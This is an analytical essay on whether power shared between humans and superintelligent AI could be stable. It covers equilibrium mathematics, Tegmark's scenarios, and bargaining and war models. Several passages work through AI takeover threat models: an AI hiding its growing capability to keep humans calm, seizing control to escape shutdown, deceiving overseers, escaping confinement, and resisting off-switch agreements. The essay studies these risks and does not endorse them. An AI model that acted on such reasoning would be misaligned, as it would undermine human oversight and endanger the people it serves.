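# Is shared power between humans and superintelligence an equilibrium or a knife-edge?

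## What would it mean for shared power to be stable?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans, both individually and in organisations, at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built it, but many of the largest AI organisations now treat human-level AI as a target for the next decade, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*. Economists, game theorists and philosophers have begun to ask what would happen to human power if AI kept improving past that level. One question is whether humans and superintelligent AI could both hold real power for a long time, or whether any such arrangement would shift until one side held all of it.

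The definition of superintelligence needs limits, because unlimited powers would settle the question in advance. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, describe a system that reliably outperforms a hypothetical team of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and that finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time. They add that it would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Such a system might still need chips, electricity or land that someone else controls. A mixed arrangement is any state in which humans and AI each hold power that the other cannot simply override. For example, humans might own the power stations while an AI runs a grid that they depend on too much to switch off.

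Pessimists doubt that this could last. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) grants that a deal between humans and AI is possible, and that peace is stable when each side sees that an attack could bring its own ruin. But such deals depend on a balance of power, and the paper predicts an immense imbalance. It compares AI to an invasive species. AI might not depend on humans the way a predator depends on its prey, because developers are building systems to do what humans do.

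Optimists have different reasons for hope, and Mohseni (2026) collects them in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* to argue against most of them. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks most humans may keep well-paid work even if AI does every task better, because the total amount of AI is limited. But he concedes that if energy can be turned into computing power, starving humans to make more AI could be profitable. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to stay subservient because humans set its goals. The economist Robin Hanson relies on law that all parties accept, with humans living on income from what they own. Others make the answer conditional. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026), for example, describes mutual benefit as "neither unconditional harmony nor inevitable domination".

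### A one-variable example

People on all sides of this argument use the word "stable", and they do not all mean the same thing by it. A small piece of mathematics helps. Let the human share, h, be the part of total power that humans hold, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). One number is a crude stand-in for power, and models with more variables can do things that a single share cannot, such as go round in cycles, but one number is enough to show what the disagreement is about. Suppose the share changes over time according to

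dh/dt = r·h(1−h)(h−c), with c = 0.4.

The left side is the rate at which the human share changes. On the right, r is a positive number that sets the pace. The factor h(1−h) is zero when h is 0 or 1, which keeps the share between those values. The last factor determines whether the share rises or falls.

An equilibrium is a state that stays as it is if nothing disturbs it. The equilibria here are h = 0, h = 0.4 and h = 1. If the share rises slightly from 0.4 to 0.41, the last factor becomes +0.01 and the share starts to grow. As the share grows, so does the last factor, which makes the share grow faster until it reaches 1 and humans have full control. If the share drops to 0.39 instead, the same process runs in the other direction and the share falls to 0. A knife-edge is an equilibrium like the one at 0.4, where any small disturbance grows until the system reaches another state.

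Even on a knife-edge, the balance of power can shift slowly. When the share is close to 0.4, its distance from 0.4 grows at a rate of 0.24r, so if r is 1 per year, the distance doubles about every three years. A share that starts at 0.41 takes about nine years to pass 0.5 and about seventeen to reach 0.9.

The two ends of this system are attractors, which are states the system moves toward. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. Starting points above 0.4 are in the basin of full human control, and those below 0.4 are in the basin of full AI dominance.

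Reversing the last factor to (c−h) makes the middle a stable equilibrium. A share of 0.41 now falls back to 0.4, and a share of 0.39 climbs to it. The equilibrium's basin is every share except the two end points, so even shares of 0.9 and 0.05 move to 0.4.

The two versions differ only in a sign, and the dispute about shared power is largely about that sign, which represents whether having more power makes it easier or harder to gain still more. If a side that gets ahead can use its lead to get further ahead, shared power is a knife-edge. If each gain makes the next one harder, because rivals push back or the leader starts to damage something it needs, shared power is stable.

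Biologists and economists know this equation as the replicator equation for two competing types, in which a type spreads when it earns more than the average. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, sort its behaviour into four cases. Under dominance, one type does better whatever the mix, and it takes over. Under bistability, each type does better where it is already common, which gives the knife-edge. Under coexistence, each does better where it is rare, which gives the stable middle. Under neutrality, neither type ever does better and every mix is an equilibrium, but they treat this as a special case that would need an exact coincidence of payoffs.

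Both signs can appear in one model of humans and AI. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies AI systems that sometimes fail in large numbers together, because they share software and hardware, and that humans can then restore. If humans favour the systems that have helped them, AI systems benefit from helping humans. A larger human population can restore more systems, which increases this benefit, so the human population grows further. The loop also runs in reverse, because fewer humans can restore fewer systems, which gives AI systems less reason to help humans and shrinks the human population further. When AI can grow without human assistance, this feedback can reinforce human growth or decline, much as (h−c) does. When AI systems cannot restore themselves, human decline weakens them too. Their numbers drop with each failure, as does the harm they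 do, and under the model's assumptions the human population never reaches zero, so near zero, at least, the model behaves like (c−h).

### When the background moves

So far c has been constant, but it might depend on how capable AI is. In the stable version, suppose c falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and then to 0 as AI gets better at doing without humans. The human share falls with it, settling at each new level without a crisis. When c reaches 0, the middle equilibrium merges with full AI dominance, and from then on any human share falls to zero. This is called a bifurcation, a change in a background condition that makes an equilibrium appear, disappear or lose its stability.

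In the knife-edge version, changing conditions can also put humans at risk even if they give up none of their share. A human share of 0.6 is safe while the threshold c is 0.4, but if rising AI capability pushes c up to 0.7, the same share lies in the wrong basin.

Random shocks can push a system into an absorbing state, which it can enter but never leave. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that sees such a state close ahead, because switching on a superintelligence before solving the problem of aligning its goals would make it permanently impossible to regain control. In the equation with the reversed sign, even a tiny human share grows back, but a share of exactly zero does not, and shocks can carry a system to zero from a middle that looks secure. Traulsen and Hauert show that in finite populations, chance eventually eliminates one type even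 where the plain equation predicts lasting coexistence, though the average wait grows exponentially with the size of the population. A state that is certain or likely to end eventually, but can last a long time first, is called metastable. Many arrangements that people call stable may only be metastable.

### Four claims that people run together

With these terms in hand, "shared power is unstable" turns out to cover several different claims, and the hopeful reply covers one more.

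| Claim | Last factor in the example | What happens to the human share |
|---|---|---|
| There is no middle equilibrium | A constant, such as −1 | It falls to 0 from any starting point below 1 |
| There is one, and it is unstable | (h−c) | It goes to 1 or to 0, depending on the start |
| It is stable only until AI capability passes some point | (c−h), with c falling to 0 as capability rises | It follows c down, then vanishes |
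| It is stable indefinitely | (c−h), with c above 0 at every level of capability | It settles at c and stays there |

If there is no equilibrium between human control and AI control, people can only choose which of the two to aim for, or how to slow the slide. If shared power is a knife-edge, the starting position is decisive, though constant correction might hold the balance for a while. If shared power is stable only up to some level of AI capability, it will look healthy until AI reaches that level, so its good record so far is weak evidence that it will last. Only indefinite stability would let humans stop worrying about the balance, but it is also the hardest to establish, because it has to hold for AI systems far beyond any that exist.

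Mohseni's main argument is about a threshold rather than a knife-edge, although the title contains the word "unstable". Mohseni models humans and AI as two parties bargaining over a fixed stock of resources, and gives the AI a degree of independence, θ, between 0 (it produces nothing without humans) and 1 (it produces just as much without them). An AI that does not care about humans will give them at most the fraction 1−θ of the resources, because that is what their cooperation is worth to it. Suppose AI has made resources five times as productive in human hands. In the formula Mohseni uses for computations, humans then need a fifth of the total to be as well off as they were before AI. Provided that this fifth is also enough to sustain human labour and institutions, a bargain that benefits both sides is possible only if θ is below 0.8. Capability does not appear in this condition, but it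 matters because Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that more capable AI will also be more independent.

The same paper does contain a true knife-edge elsewhere. It arises in a population of AI variants where those that keep more resources spread faster. Aligned variants, whose goals include what humans want, leave humans 30% of the resources. Misaligned variants leave them nothing, but lose an average of half their resources to sanctions when every monitor is doing its job. The monitors come from the same AI population, so sanctions weaken as misaligned variants spread. With these numbers (chosen here for illustration), Mohseni's formula puts the tipping point at a misaligned share of 40%. Misaligned variants die out below that share and take over above it.

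### Stable is not the same as good

Shared power might be stable and still leave humans badly off. In bargaining theory, a party can count on getting only its disagreement point, which is what it would have if bargaining failed. If a stronger party can make failure painful, the weaker party's disagreement point drops below what it had before the two met. Mohseni concludes that an agreement can be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both sides and still leave the weaker one worse off than if they had never dealt with each other. For example, if conflict would reduce human welfare to half its pre-AI level, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power would need to offer humans little more than that half, unless they needed more to keep working.

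*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reaches a similar middle outcome by a different argument. It assumes that the AI is misaligned, acquisitive and stronger than humans, and considers what would be in its interest. If humans can move between rival AIs, an AI that plunders heavily drives them away and loses future income. If they can't move, they can still threaten to produce only enough to live on, which would leave nothing worth taking. So the AI takes some of what humans make and leaves the rest. This may well be an equilibrium, like the one between medieval lords and the peasants they left with enough seed for the next harvest.

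An unstable arrangement also need not end in disaster, since it could tip into full human control. Even full AI dominance might be better for humans than a predatory balance, if the AI's goals gave great weight to human welfare. And shared power could continue after the relationship stopped being mutually beneficial in Mohseni's sense, because humans could keep a share of power too small to leave them as well off as before.

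### Where the question is being asked

The question gets some academic attention at a series of workshops on what the organisers call post-AGI civilizational equilibria. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at roughly human level across most cognitive tasks.) According to *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025), David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit organised the first in July 2025, alongside a large machine-learning conference. Questions in the announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, included which positive equilibria are stable, "if any", and whether future civilisations have several different basins of attraction.

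The workshop programme included one direct disagreement about whether feedback from competition is stabilising or destabilising, though it concerned competition between states rather than between humans and AI. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist who worked with Allan Dafoe, argued that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Liam Patell replied that if there are only two states, an equilibrium exists in which citizens keep their welfare.

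In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Duvenaud, one of the organisers, says that no one has yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". The *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* adds that doom is not obvious either, but that the best plan still seems to be to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights hold. This is one organiser's judgement after a day of talks, many of them under ten minutes long, and he regretted not having pressed the speakers for more precise hypotheses. A shortage of proposals does not prove that no stable middle exists, but anyone who claims one has to build the case almost from scratch. The organisers were still asking whether any equilibrium would preserve human values that bring no competitive advantage when they planned the third workshop, set for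 May 2026 in Berkeley.

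## What forms could shared power take, and which have been judged stable?

Well before these workshops began, Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, sketched twelve possible outcomes of the attempt to build superintelligence. In six, humans live alongside at least one superintelligence. In two, AI replaces humans, either by killing them or by giving them a pleasant last generation. The other four end with no superintelligence, because people never develop one, suppress the research, abandon modern technology or destroy themselves.

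### Twelve scenarios

Tegmark's "libertarian utopia" scenario divides the Earth into three kinds of zone. Competing superintelligences own the machine zones, which they fill with factories and computers. Humans, machines and mixtures of the two share the mixed zones. Only humans live in the third kind, where they have forbidden the sale of property to non-humans. The AIs have agreed on only one law, which protects private property whoever owns it. Land is the only thing humans own that the machines want to buy, so most landowners in the mixed zones have sold a little for a permanent income.

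Of the twelve scenarios, this one comes closest to a mixed arrangement. If the AIs enforce property law on one another, no single AI can seize a human's land, but together they could, since nobody else can challenge them. Tegmark says it is "not clear that it would be stable and last". The AIs might merge, or the smartest might take over. They also need nothing from humans, so it is hard to see why they would keep respecting human property. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects them to respect humans for having created them, but Tegmark warns against assuming that machines feel gratitude. AIs that did respect property could still acquire the land legally. They could offer a life of luxury or a cure for a sick child in exchange, and persuade people in the human-only zones to campaign for allowing sales. Falling birth rates might leave the AIs the remaining land within a few thousand years.

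An "enslaved god" is a superintelligence that humans confine and put to work, while they decide how to use what it invents. Tegmark thinks escape would be hard to prevent, and that caution would limit the AI's usefulness, because the safest keepers would use only inventions that people can understand and build themselves. If rival groups each held such an AI, the situation might be "rather unstable and short-lived". Whoever believed they had the stronger AI would be tempted to strike first, and the weaker side would be tempted to loosen its AI's restraints rather than lose. Having only one confined AI would remove this rivalry, but its keepers would have to govern themselves well for a very long time, and their goals could drift within a few generations. Most organisations fall apart after years or decades, and the Catholic Church is the only one Tegmark credits with lasting two millennia.

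A gatekeeper is a superintelligence whose only goal is to stop anyone from building another one, while interfering as little as possible. Humans decide everything else. Tegmark, who credits the idea to his colleague Anthony Aguirre, thinks a gatekeeper might let humans stay in charge "rather indefinitely". He says nothing as favourable about any other arrangement that includes a superintelligence. A gatekeeper would work only if it kept its goal unchanged while improving itself, and it would hold back human technology forever. It would not protect humans from other dangers, even extinction.

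In the three remaining cases of coexistence, a single AI has the final say on everything. A benevolent dictator rules openly and lets people choose between regions with different local rules. A protector god hides and nudges events so gently that people feel in control. A zookeeper keeps some humans as curiosities, using almost none of its resources. Tegmark describes what people might dislike about living under each, but doesn't say whether he thinks the arrangement would last.

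Tegmark doubts the stability of arrangements in which several owners or jailers have to keep one another in check, and he is more confident in those where one system can block any challenge. Two of his worlds without superintelligence fit this pattern. He thinks a society that has abolished property and still does its own inventing "may be unstable and untenable in the long term", because progress would eventually produce superintelligence, whereas a global surveillance state that bans AI research lasts "many millennia". The pattern is only weak evidence that power tends to concentrate, because Tegmark did not set out to test that view, and his silence about the zookeeper is no evidence that the zoo would be permanent.

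His list gives two reasons why a superintelligence might live peacefully with humans: they force it to, or it wants to. He also leaves out a third, that an AI that does not care about humans might still gain from dealing with them, because the AIs in his scenarios do all human work better and more cheaply. Much of the later writing tries to supply this third reason.

### One ruler or many

The philosopher Nick Bostrom draws a simpler contrast between a singleton, a world with one top decision-maker, and a multipolar world, which has several. The single decision-maker could be an AI or a human government. Tegmark links the outcome to the speed of AI progress. If AI goes from below human level to far above it in days, the first system could take over before anyone copied it. If the change takes decades, competitors can catch up, and competition limits the profits a leader would need to extend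 its lead.

Tegmark thinks that a world of competing nations and a world under one government can both be Nash equilibria, situations in which no party would gain by changing its strategy while the others kept theirs. Today's competing nations are in one. He suspects that a world government would be another, even with present technology, although people may be unable or unwilling to switch to it. He adds that a hierarchy can last only if the condition also holds between its levels. For example, citizens who get too little from their government may overthrow it.

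Humans ruled by AIs would find this condition hard to meet. Citizens have leverage over a government because it needs their work, taxes and obedience, and they can withhold these or inflict harm if cooperation ends. Humans would need comparable leverage, based on something a superintelligence could not easily replace. Even a Nash equilibrium might not last, because it only means that nobody gains by changing course at today's payoffs, and AI progress changes the payoffs.

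Physics may limit how far even a singleton can centralise. A message takes about a tenth of a second to cross the Earth and return. Tegmark estimates that for a small AI performing a billion operations a second, this wait would be like four months for a human. A planet-wide AI would therefore have to leave many decisions to its parts and keep those parts from rebelling. But giving the AI's parts more independence does not give humans any power.

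### Newer proposals

In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Guive Assadi offers a reason the libertarian utopia could be stable. He wants humans to grant AIs property rights so that AIs come to rely on the same legal system as humans. Robbing or killing humans would then undermine a system that is extremely valuable to the AIs. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* (If Anyone Builds It) objects that AIs could agree on property rules among themselves and leave humans out, as humans did with dodos and, until fairly recently, with people from other cultures.

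The stability of shared power depends mainly on whether AIs could exclude humans without alarming one another. One topic of the AXRP episode is why an AI might fear being excluded next. If AIs differ widely in ability, the weaker ones have good reason to worry about a rule that lets the strong rob the weak. But if they are all roughly equal and far more capable than humans, a rule that excludes only humans might not worry any of them.

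*Consider granting AIs freedom* makes a similar argument against the enslaved god scenario. AIs with no legal way to pursue their goals would have a reason to deceive their overseers and evade shutdown, and humans would have to keep outwitting increasingly capable systems. The essay describes this arms race as "inherently unstable". If so, human control is unlikely to last, but free AIs would not necessarily leave humans with much.

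Some recent typologies mainly address how human communities could coexist. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) starts from the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of a world of many different utopias, and classifies such worlds by how well each community preserves its culture and how easily people and ideas cross its borders. Strong cultures with open borders produce the outcome Ramsahoye hopes for, in which many cultures last and people can move between them. If cultures are weak and borders are open, one culture spreads everywhere. If borders are closed, strong cultures trap their members and weak ones stagnate.

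Ramsahoye calls these four outcomes attractor states, and today's world a "semi-stable multi-cultural equilibrium" that AI could steady or upset. The desired outcome requires borders open enough for people to leave but protected enough to keep a hostile culture from taking over. The grid has only "high" and "low" settings, so it cannot show how wide this safe range is or which way a world just outside it would move. The grid also omits humans' share of power, and an AI could run any of these communities.

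Other ideas have more explicit requirements. One is a cosmic bargain, in which humans accept a limited part of the universe in exchange for survival and freedom within it. Humans would need something to bargain with, unless the AIs offered the deal anyway. Either way, something would have to hold the AIs to it afterwards. Another hope is that AI will make everyone so rich that fighting over shares is no longer worthwhile. This works only if the parties care more about how much they have than about who has the most, and if defence takes fewer resources than attack.

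Another proposal is to guarantee everyone the right to leave any society they dislike. This right would need an enforcer strong enough to overrule anyone who blocks the exit. People could then choose among different societies, but they could not leave the enforcer's reach.

The table compares the main arrangements, including those in which humans survive but have little say.

| Arrangement | Who decides what | What would hold it in place | Its author's view of its stability |
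|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia (Tegmark) | Owners decide about their own property, and AIs own most of it | The AIs' agreement to protect all private property | Doubtful: one AI could win, and AIs do not need humans and could talk them out of their land |
| Gatekeeper (Tegmark) | Humans decide everything except whether to build another superintelligence | A goal that survives the AI's self-improvement | Could last "rather indefinitely", because the AI blocks any rival |
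| One enslaved god (Tegmark) | The humans who hold the AI | Confinement, and good government among the keepers | No overall verdict, but the AI could escape and the keepers' goals could drift |
| Several enslaved gods (Tegmark) | Rival groups of humans | Confinement, and a balance between the groups | "Rather unstable and short-lived", because of the temptation to strike first |
| Benevolent dictator (Tegmark) | The AI makes the rules, and humans choose how to live within them | The AI's goals and total surveillance | None given |
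| Protector god (Tegmark) | Humans make most decisions, and the AI intervenes in secret | The AI's goals and its ability to hide | None given |
| Zookeeper (Tegmark) | The AI | The AI's curiosity and the low cost of keeping humans | None given |
| Property rights for AIs (Assadi on AXRP) | Humans and AIs each control what they own | The AIs' reliance on a shared legal system | Expects AIs not to rob or kill humans, because this would undermine the system |
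| Human control without AI rights (*Consider granting AIs freedom*) | Humans | Monitoring and the threat of shutdown | "Inherently unstable", because it sets off an arms race |
| Many self-governing cultures (Ramsahoye) | Each community decides for itself | Strong cultures and partly open borders | A possible equilibrium, under threat from takeover, isolation and collapse |

### Growiec's sudden break

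The economist Jakub Growiec is more pessimistic than any of these authors about a middle state. In a January 2026 essay, he describes AI as a tool that still obeys people and makes their thinking more productive. He names three thresholds that would end this: AI becomes superhuman at making and carrying out long-term plans, it replaces human thought instead of complementing it, or it starts improving itself. He expects humans to lose control once AI passes any one of them, and thinks it may pass all three at about the same time. Because nobody knows where the thresholds are, people would learn only afterwards that AI had crossed one. He compares the process to a speculative bubble, in which human control grows along with the tools until it suddenly collapses.

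Growiec holds that the present arrangement works only until AI capability passes some point. Beyond that point he sees one good outcome, in which the AI pursues humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 term for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Growiec says nobody knows how to build such an AI. He also suspects, but admits he cannot prove, that these idealised wishes include a refusal to lose control. If he is right, an AI that followed them faithfully might have to hand power back, and the good outcome would be more like a gatekeeper than a benevolent dictator.

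But researchers disagree about whether anyone could build a gatekeeper. Tegmark imagines giving the AI a simple goal that it keeps as it improves. Growiec doubts that developers could specify a superintelligence's goal so precisely. Even if they could, he argues, the AI would still seek survival and resources, since these help with almost any goal.

Some of the thresholds fit a sudden break better than others. Self-improvement could plausibly speed up quickly, and an AI able to carry out long-term plans could plausibly seize an opportunity. But AI can replace human thought one task at a time. An AI with no plans of its own would not seize power merely by doing people's thinking for them, though people might slowly lose influence as they came to depend on it. Growiec knows of this slower possibility but worries about it less.

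He also expects a single AI to win, because it could copy itself almost instantly across internet-connected data centres. Once it had spread, its copies would still have to stay united. Tegmark's fictional superintelligence, Prometheus, has to plan carefully to keep its own modules from separating.

### How much the judgments are worth

Most of these judgments are informed opinion. Tegmark meant his scenarios to help readers work out which future they would prefer, not to forecast one. He calls asking what will happen a "trick question", because people can still influence the answer, and he makes the same complaint in IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*. For that purpose, a scenario has to be vivid but can be vague about how the world gets there and what happens next. The doubts he raises are also easy to lose in summary. *AI Aftermath Scenarios*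 (Conn, 2017) reproduces his one-line summaries for the Future of Life Institute, including one in which superintelligences and humans "coexist peacefully thanks to property rights".

Judging whether an arrangement is stable requires knowing what disturbs it, how often, and whether anything restores it. Tegmark provides some of this, for example by describing a war between enslaved gods that ends with one winner or an escape. But he does not estimate how likely such events are, and his chapter on the aftermath covers ten thousand years. He calculates that if accidental nuclear war had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year, it would be about 99.995% likely to happen within that time. By the same math, an arrangement between humans and AI would need a yearly chance of collapse of about one in 14,000 for even odds of lasting that long. Nobody can estimate so small a risk for a kind of society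 that has never existed.

A list of paths would be more informative than a list of endings. Bess (2020) partly provides one in *Plan B for Strong AI*, through a series of questions: whether superintelligence is possible, whether humans will build it, whether a global hegemon will emerge if progress is slow, and how humans will relate to the machines if none does. One could assign a probability to each answer, but a decision tree includes each question only once, so it would not capture the chance that a world that had avoided a hegemon for a century could still acquire one in the next.

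## Why might the stronger side break the bargain?

Several of Tegmark's scenarios could end with one party turning on another. It is not obvious why that should happen, because fighting is destructive and both sides could avoid the losses by agreeing at once on roughly the division that a fight would produce. Political scientists face the same puzzle about wars between states, and James Fearon proposed a now classic answer in 1995. As *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* summarises it, rational states fight mainly because each has reasons to misrepresent its strength, or because they cannot trust each other to keep an agreement.

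The argument that open conflict would end shared power rests mostly on a commitment problem. An AI that keeps getting stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, so the AI would probably want more of it. While it is about as strong as humanity, it can promise to respect today's division of power, but it cannot stop its stronger future self from demanding better terms. Humans can see this coming, so they have a reason to attack while they can still win. The AI can see that too, which gives it a reason to attack first.

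The AI could break the bargain without hating anyone. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, takes from Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report on power-seeking AI the point that the danger requires only an AI that pursues goals and has an incentive to gain and keep control. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) uses an economic model to describe what could follow if nothing restrained the strong. In its "jungle equilibrium", strength decides who owns what, and someone who switches on a stronger AI can lose everything. But this happens only if the AI wants more than the combined resources of that person and everyone no stronger. An AI that wants less might leave something behind.

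### A deal that both sides want and cannot make

The philosopher Simon Goldstein has applied Fearon's theory to AI in the most detail. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), he imagines two parties who can either divide a pot of resources or fight for all of it, destroying part of it in the process. If each has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the pot, each can expect 40% of the original pot from fighting. Both therefore do better under any division that gives each of them more than 40%.

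No such division exists if both sides are too confident. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from war, and the pot is too small to give both that much. Goldstein thinks humans and AIs are unusually likely to disagree in this way. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's test score into its chance of winning a war, and there has never been a war between humans and AIs. Many people may also refuse to believe that an AI could be anything but a docile servant, and so see no need to bargain.

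Better measurement could reduce this disagreement, but it would not solve the commitment problem. Goldstein cites the political scientist Robert Powell, who argues that commitment problems can cause war even when both sides have perfect information.

Suppose humans and an AI have one unit of resources to divide today and another tomorrow. If they fought a war today, the winner would take both units, and each side would lose 0.2 units in the fighting. Humans would win with probability 0.7, so war is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2 to them and 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.4 to the AI. That adds up to 1.6, whereas peace leaves 2 to share. If humans got 1.4 and the AI got 0.6, both would be better off than if they fought.

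But suppose that the humans' chance of winning will fall to 0.1 by tomorrow, and that the damage from a war then would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. Fighting tomorrow would be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to humans, so an AI that could make a final offer would have no reason to give them anything. The most it can give them is all of today's unit, so peace is worth at most 1.0 to humans, and they do better by attacking now. The AI would gladly promise them 0.4 of tomorrow's unit to prevent the attack, but tomorrow it would have no reason to keep the promise.

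If the humans' chance of winning is still 0.6 tomorrow, fighting then would be worth 0.5 to them, so the AI would have to offer them at least 0.5. Peace could therefore give the humans up to 1.5, and they would have no reason to attack.

| Humans' chance of winning tomorrow | Most that peace can give humans | Value to humans of war today | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | Peace is possible |
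| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Humans have no preference |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | Humans attack |

The AI gets stronger in every row, but the rows differ in how much strength it gains before the next round of bargaining. Goldstein notes that, according to later work by Fearon, rational parties may still be able to avoid war if power shifts continuously. He worries more about sudden jumps, which might happen if larger AI systems unexpectedly acquired new abilities or if AI began to improve itself.

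But even a modest shift can be dangerous if a long future is at stake. Suppose that a war today would settle ten periods instead of two, that each side always loses a tenth of what is at stake by fighting, and that the AI always makes the final offer. With a 0.7 chance of winning, humans can expect 6 from fighting now. If that chance slips to 0.6 by the second period, they can expect only 4.5 from then on, so peace is worth at most 5.5 to them, even if they get everything in the first period. The same drop was harmless with only two periods, but with ten it leads to war, because humans' weaker bargaining power reduces their share in every later period.

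The example also depends on who makes the final offer. If humans could make it tomorrow, an AI with a 0.9 chance of winning would accept any share above 0.8. Humans could then get almost 0.2, so peace would be worth nearly as much to them as war.

### Who would attack, and would it settle anything?

In most of Goldstein's historical cases, a declining power attacks first. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, and some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 because it feared Russia's growing strength.

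A rising power usually does better by waiting. In the example with a 0.1 chance tomorrow, the AI gets at least 1.0 from peace and only 0.4 from a war today. It would strike first only if it expected an attack anyway and surprise gave it an advantage. If surprise raised the AI's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.5, attacking would be worth 0.8, compared with 0.4 for being attacked. Otherwise it has good reason to keep humans calm, perhaps by hiding how fast it is improving. Humans who suspected this would find its reassurances hard to believe.

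Humans might have less reason to attack than the example implies. It assumes that a human victory would last, but people who shut down one dangerous AI would still have to stop everyone else from building another. Humans might also fight one another rather than the AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* is mainly about states that attack a rival before it can develop superintelligence.

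But humans would lose their share of power even if they decided not to attack. In the example, they would get everything today and nothing tomorrow without any war. The change in relative strength causes this decline, and the commitment problem explains why it might turn violent.

Some agreements are also especially hard to reach because they would change the balance of power. Goldstein's examples are agreements about whether humans can switch an AI off and whether the AI may improve itself. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation, as do humans who allow it to improve itself. He compares this to a dispute over high ground, where whoever gets the territory can use it to win the next one.

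If war broke out, both sides might still keep some power, as human enemies sometimes do after limited wars. Goldstein argues that enemies limit their wars by recognising the same obvious stopping points, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons, often without discussing them. An AI might have no territory, cities or civilians, so humans and AIs would share fewer stopping points. Each side might then fight a total war because it expected the other to, even if both would have preferred a limited one.

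Goldstein restricts his analysis to AI with roughly human-level power. He thinks bargaining models are of little use for dramatically stronger AI, just as they are of little use for people who step on anthills, because the stronger side risks almost nothing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raises the same difficulty, since it argues that peace depends on a balance of power that it expects to disappear. Goldstein's argument therefore applies best to the period before superintelligence, when each side could still hurt the other badly. After that, the AI might be able to win with little fighting.

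### The confrontation game

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an AI would gain by seizing control. In his model, the AI earns one unit of reward in each period until humans shut it down, which they do with probability p per period. The AI values reward in the next period at a fraction γ (gamma) of reward now, so a patient AI has a γ close to 1. If it cooperates forever, it can expect a total of

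1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

It can also seize control, which always works. It then pays a one-time cost C and earns nothing else in that period, but it collects its reward forever afterwards with no risk of shutdown. This is worth

γ/(1 − γ) − C.

Saklakov defines the AI's confrontation incentive as the value it expects from taking over minus the value it expects from cooperating. Suppose γ, which measures how much the AI values the future, is 0.99, and humans have a 1% chance of shutting the AI down in each period. Cooperation is then worth 50.25 and a takeover without losses is worth 99, so the AI gains from a takeover if it loses less than 48.75 in the fight. A less patient AI with a γ of 0.9, facing a 10% risk of shutdown, would accept a loss of only about 3.7. If γ is 0.5, the AI does not fight even when the risk is 50% and it would lose nothing by fighting, because it cares too little about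 the future.

Saklakov then adds a human player, who can trust the AI or try to shut it down first. If the AI's incentive to fight is negative, peace can be an equilibrium, because the AI would lose by fighting and humans would lose a useful AI by shutting it down. If the incentive is zero or positive, he concludes that there is no stable peaceful equilibrium. Humans expect such an AI to turn on them if they trust it, so they try to shut it down, and an AI that expects this fights.

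The argument is weakest when the AI's incentive to fight is exactly zero. The AI then gains nothing by fighting, so trust and cooperation form an equilibrium in the ordinary sense, though a tiny change in the AI's payoffs could destroy it. A nonnegative incentive therefore rules out peace only if an indifferent AI chooses to fight, or if "stable" means that peace must survive small changes in payoffs.

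A more serious problem is that Saklakov treats the risk of shutdown as fixed when he calculates the incentive, but then lets humans choose whether to trust the AI. If they trusted it completely, that risk would be zero and his formula would give an incentive of −C − 1, which is negative however patient the AI is. In this model, a takeover gives the AI safety from shutdown but no extra resources, so an AI that already felt safe would have no reason to fight. Peace could be self-fulfilling if humans could promise never to shut the AI down. But humans might change their minds, so they have a commitment problem of their own. They could make the promise binding by destroying the off-switch, but they would then give up one of the few powers that the AI could not simply override.

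The model also assumes that a takeover cannot fail. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes instead that a rational AI attempts a takeover only if it sees a realistic chance of success. If a failed attempt meant permanent shutdown, Saklakov's patient AI would need about a 51% chance of success for a takeover to be worthwhile, even if the attempt had no other downside. An AI that expected to become much stronger might do better to wait, and Saklakov acknowledges that this would complicate his analysis.

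Peace also requires humans to know that the AI's incentive to take over is negative. Saklakov notes that calculating this incentive can be too difficult in practice, because it means solving the AI's own planning problem. Humans might therefore attack an AI that had no intention of fighting.

### Could humans keep up?

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, whom Tegmark credits with the gatekeeper idea, argues that humans would lose control even if they began with every advantage. For meaningful control, he says, people must be able to understand the AI, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that they could not do this for long against a superintelligence, which would be faster and better at strategy. Competition between developers would make matters worse by rewarding those who delegated more to AI.

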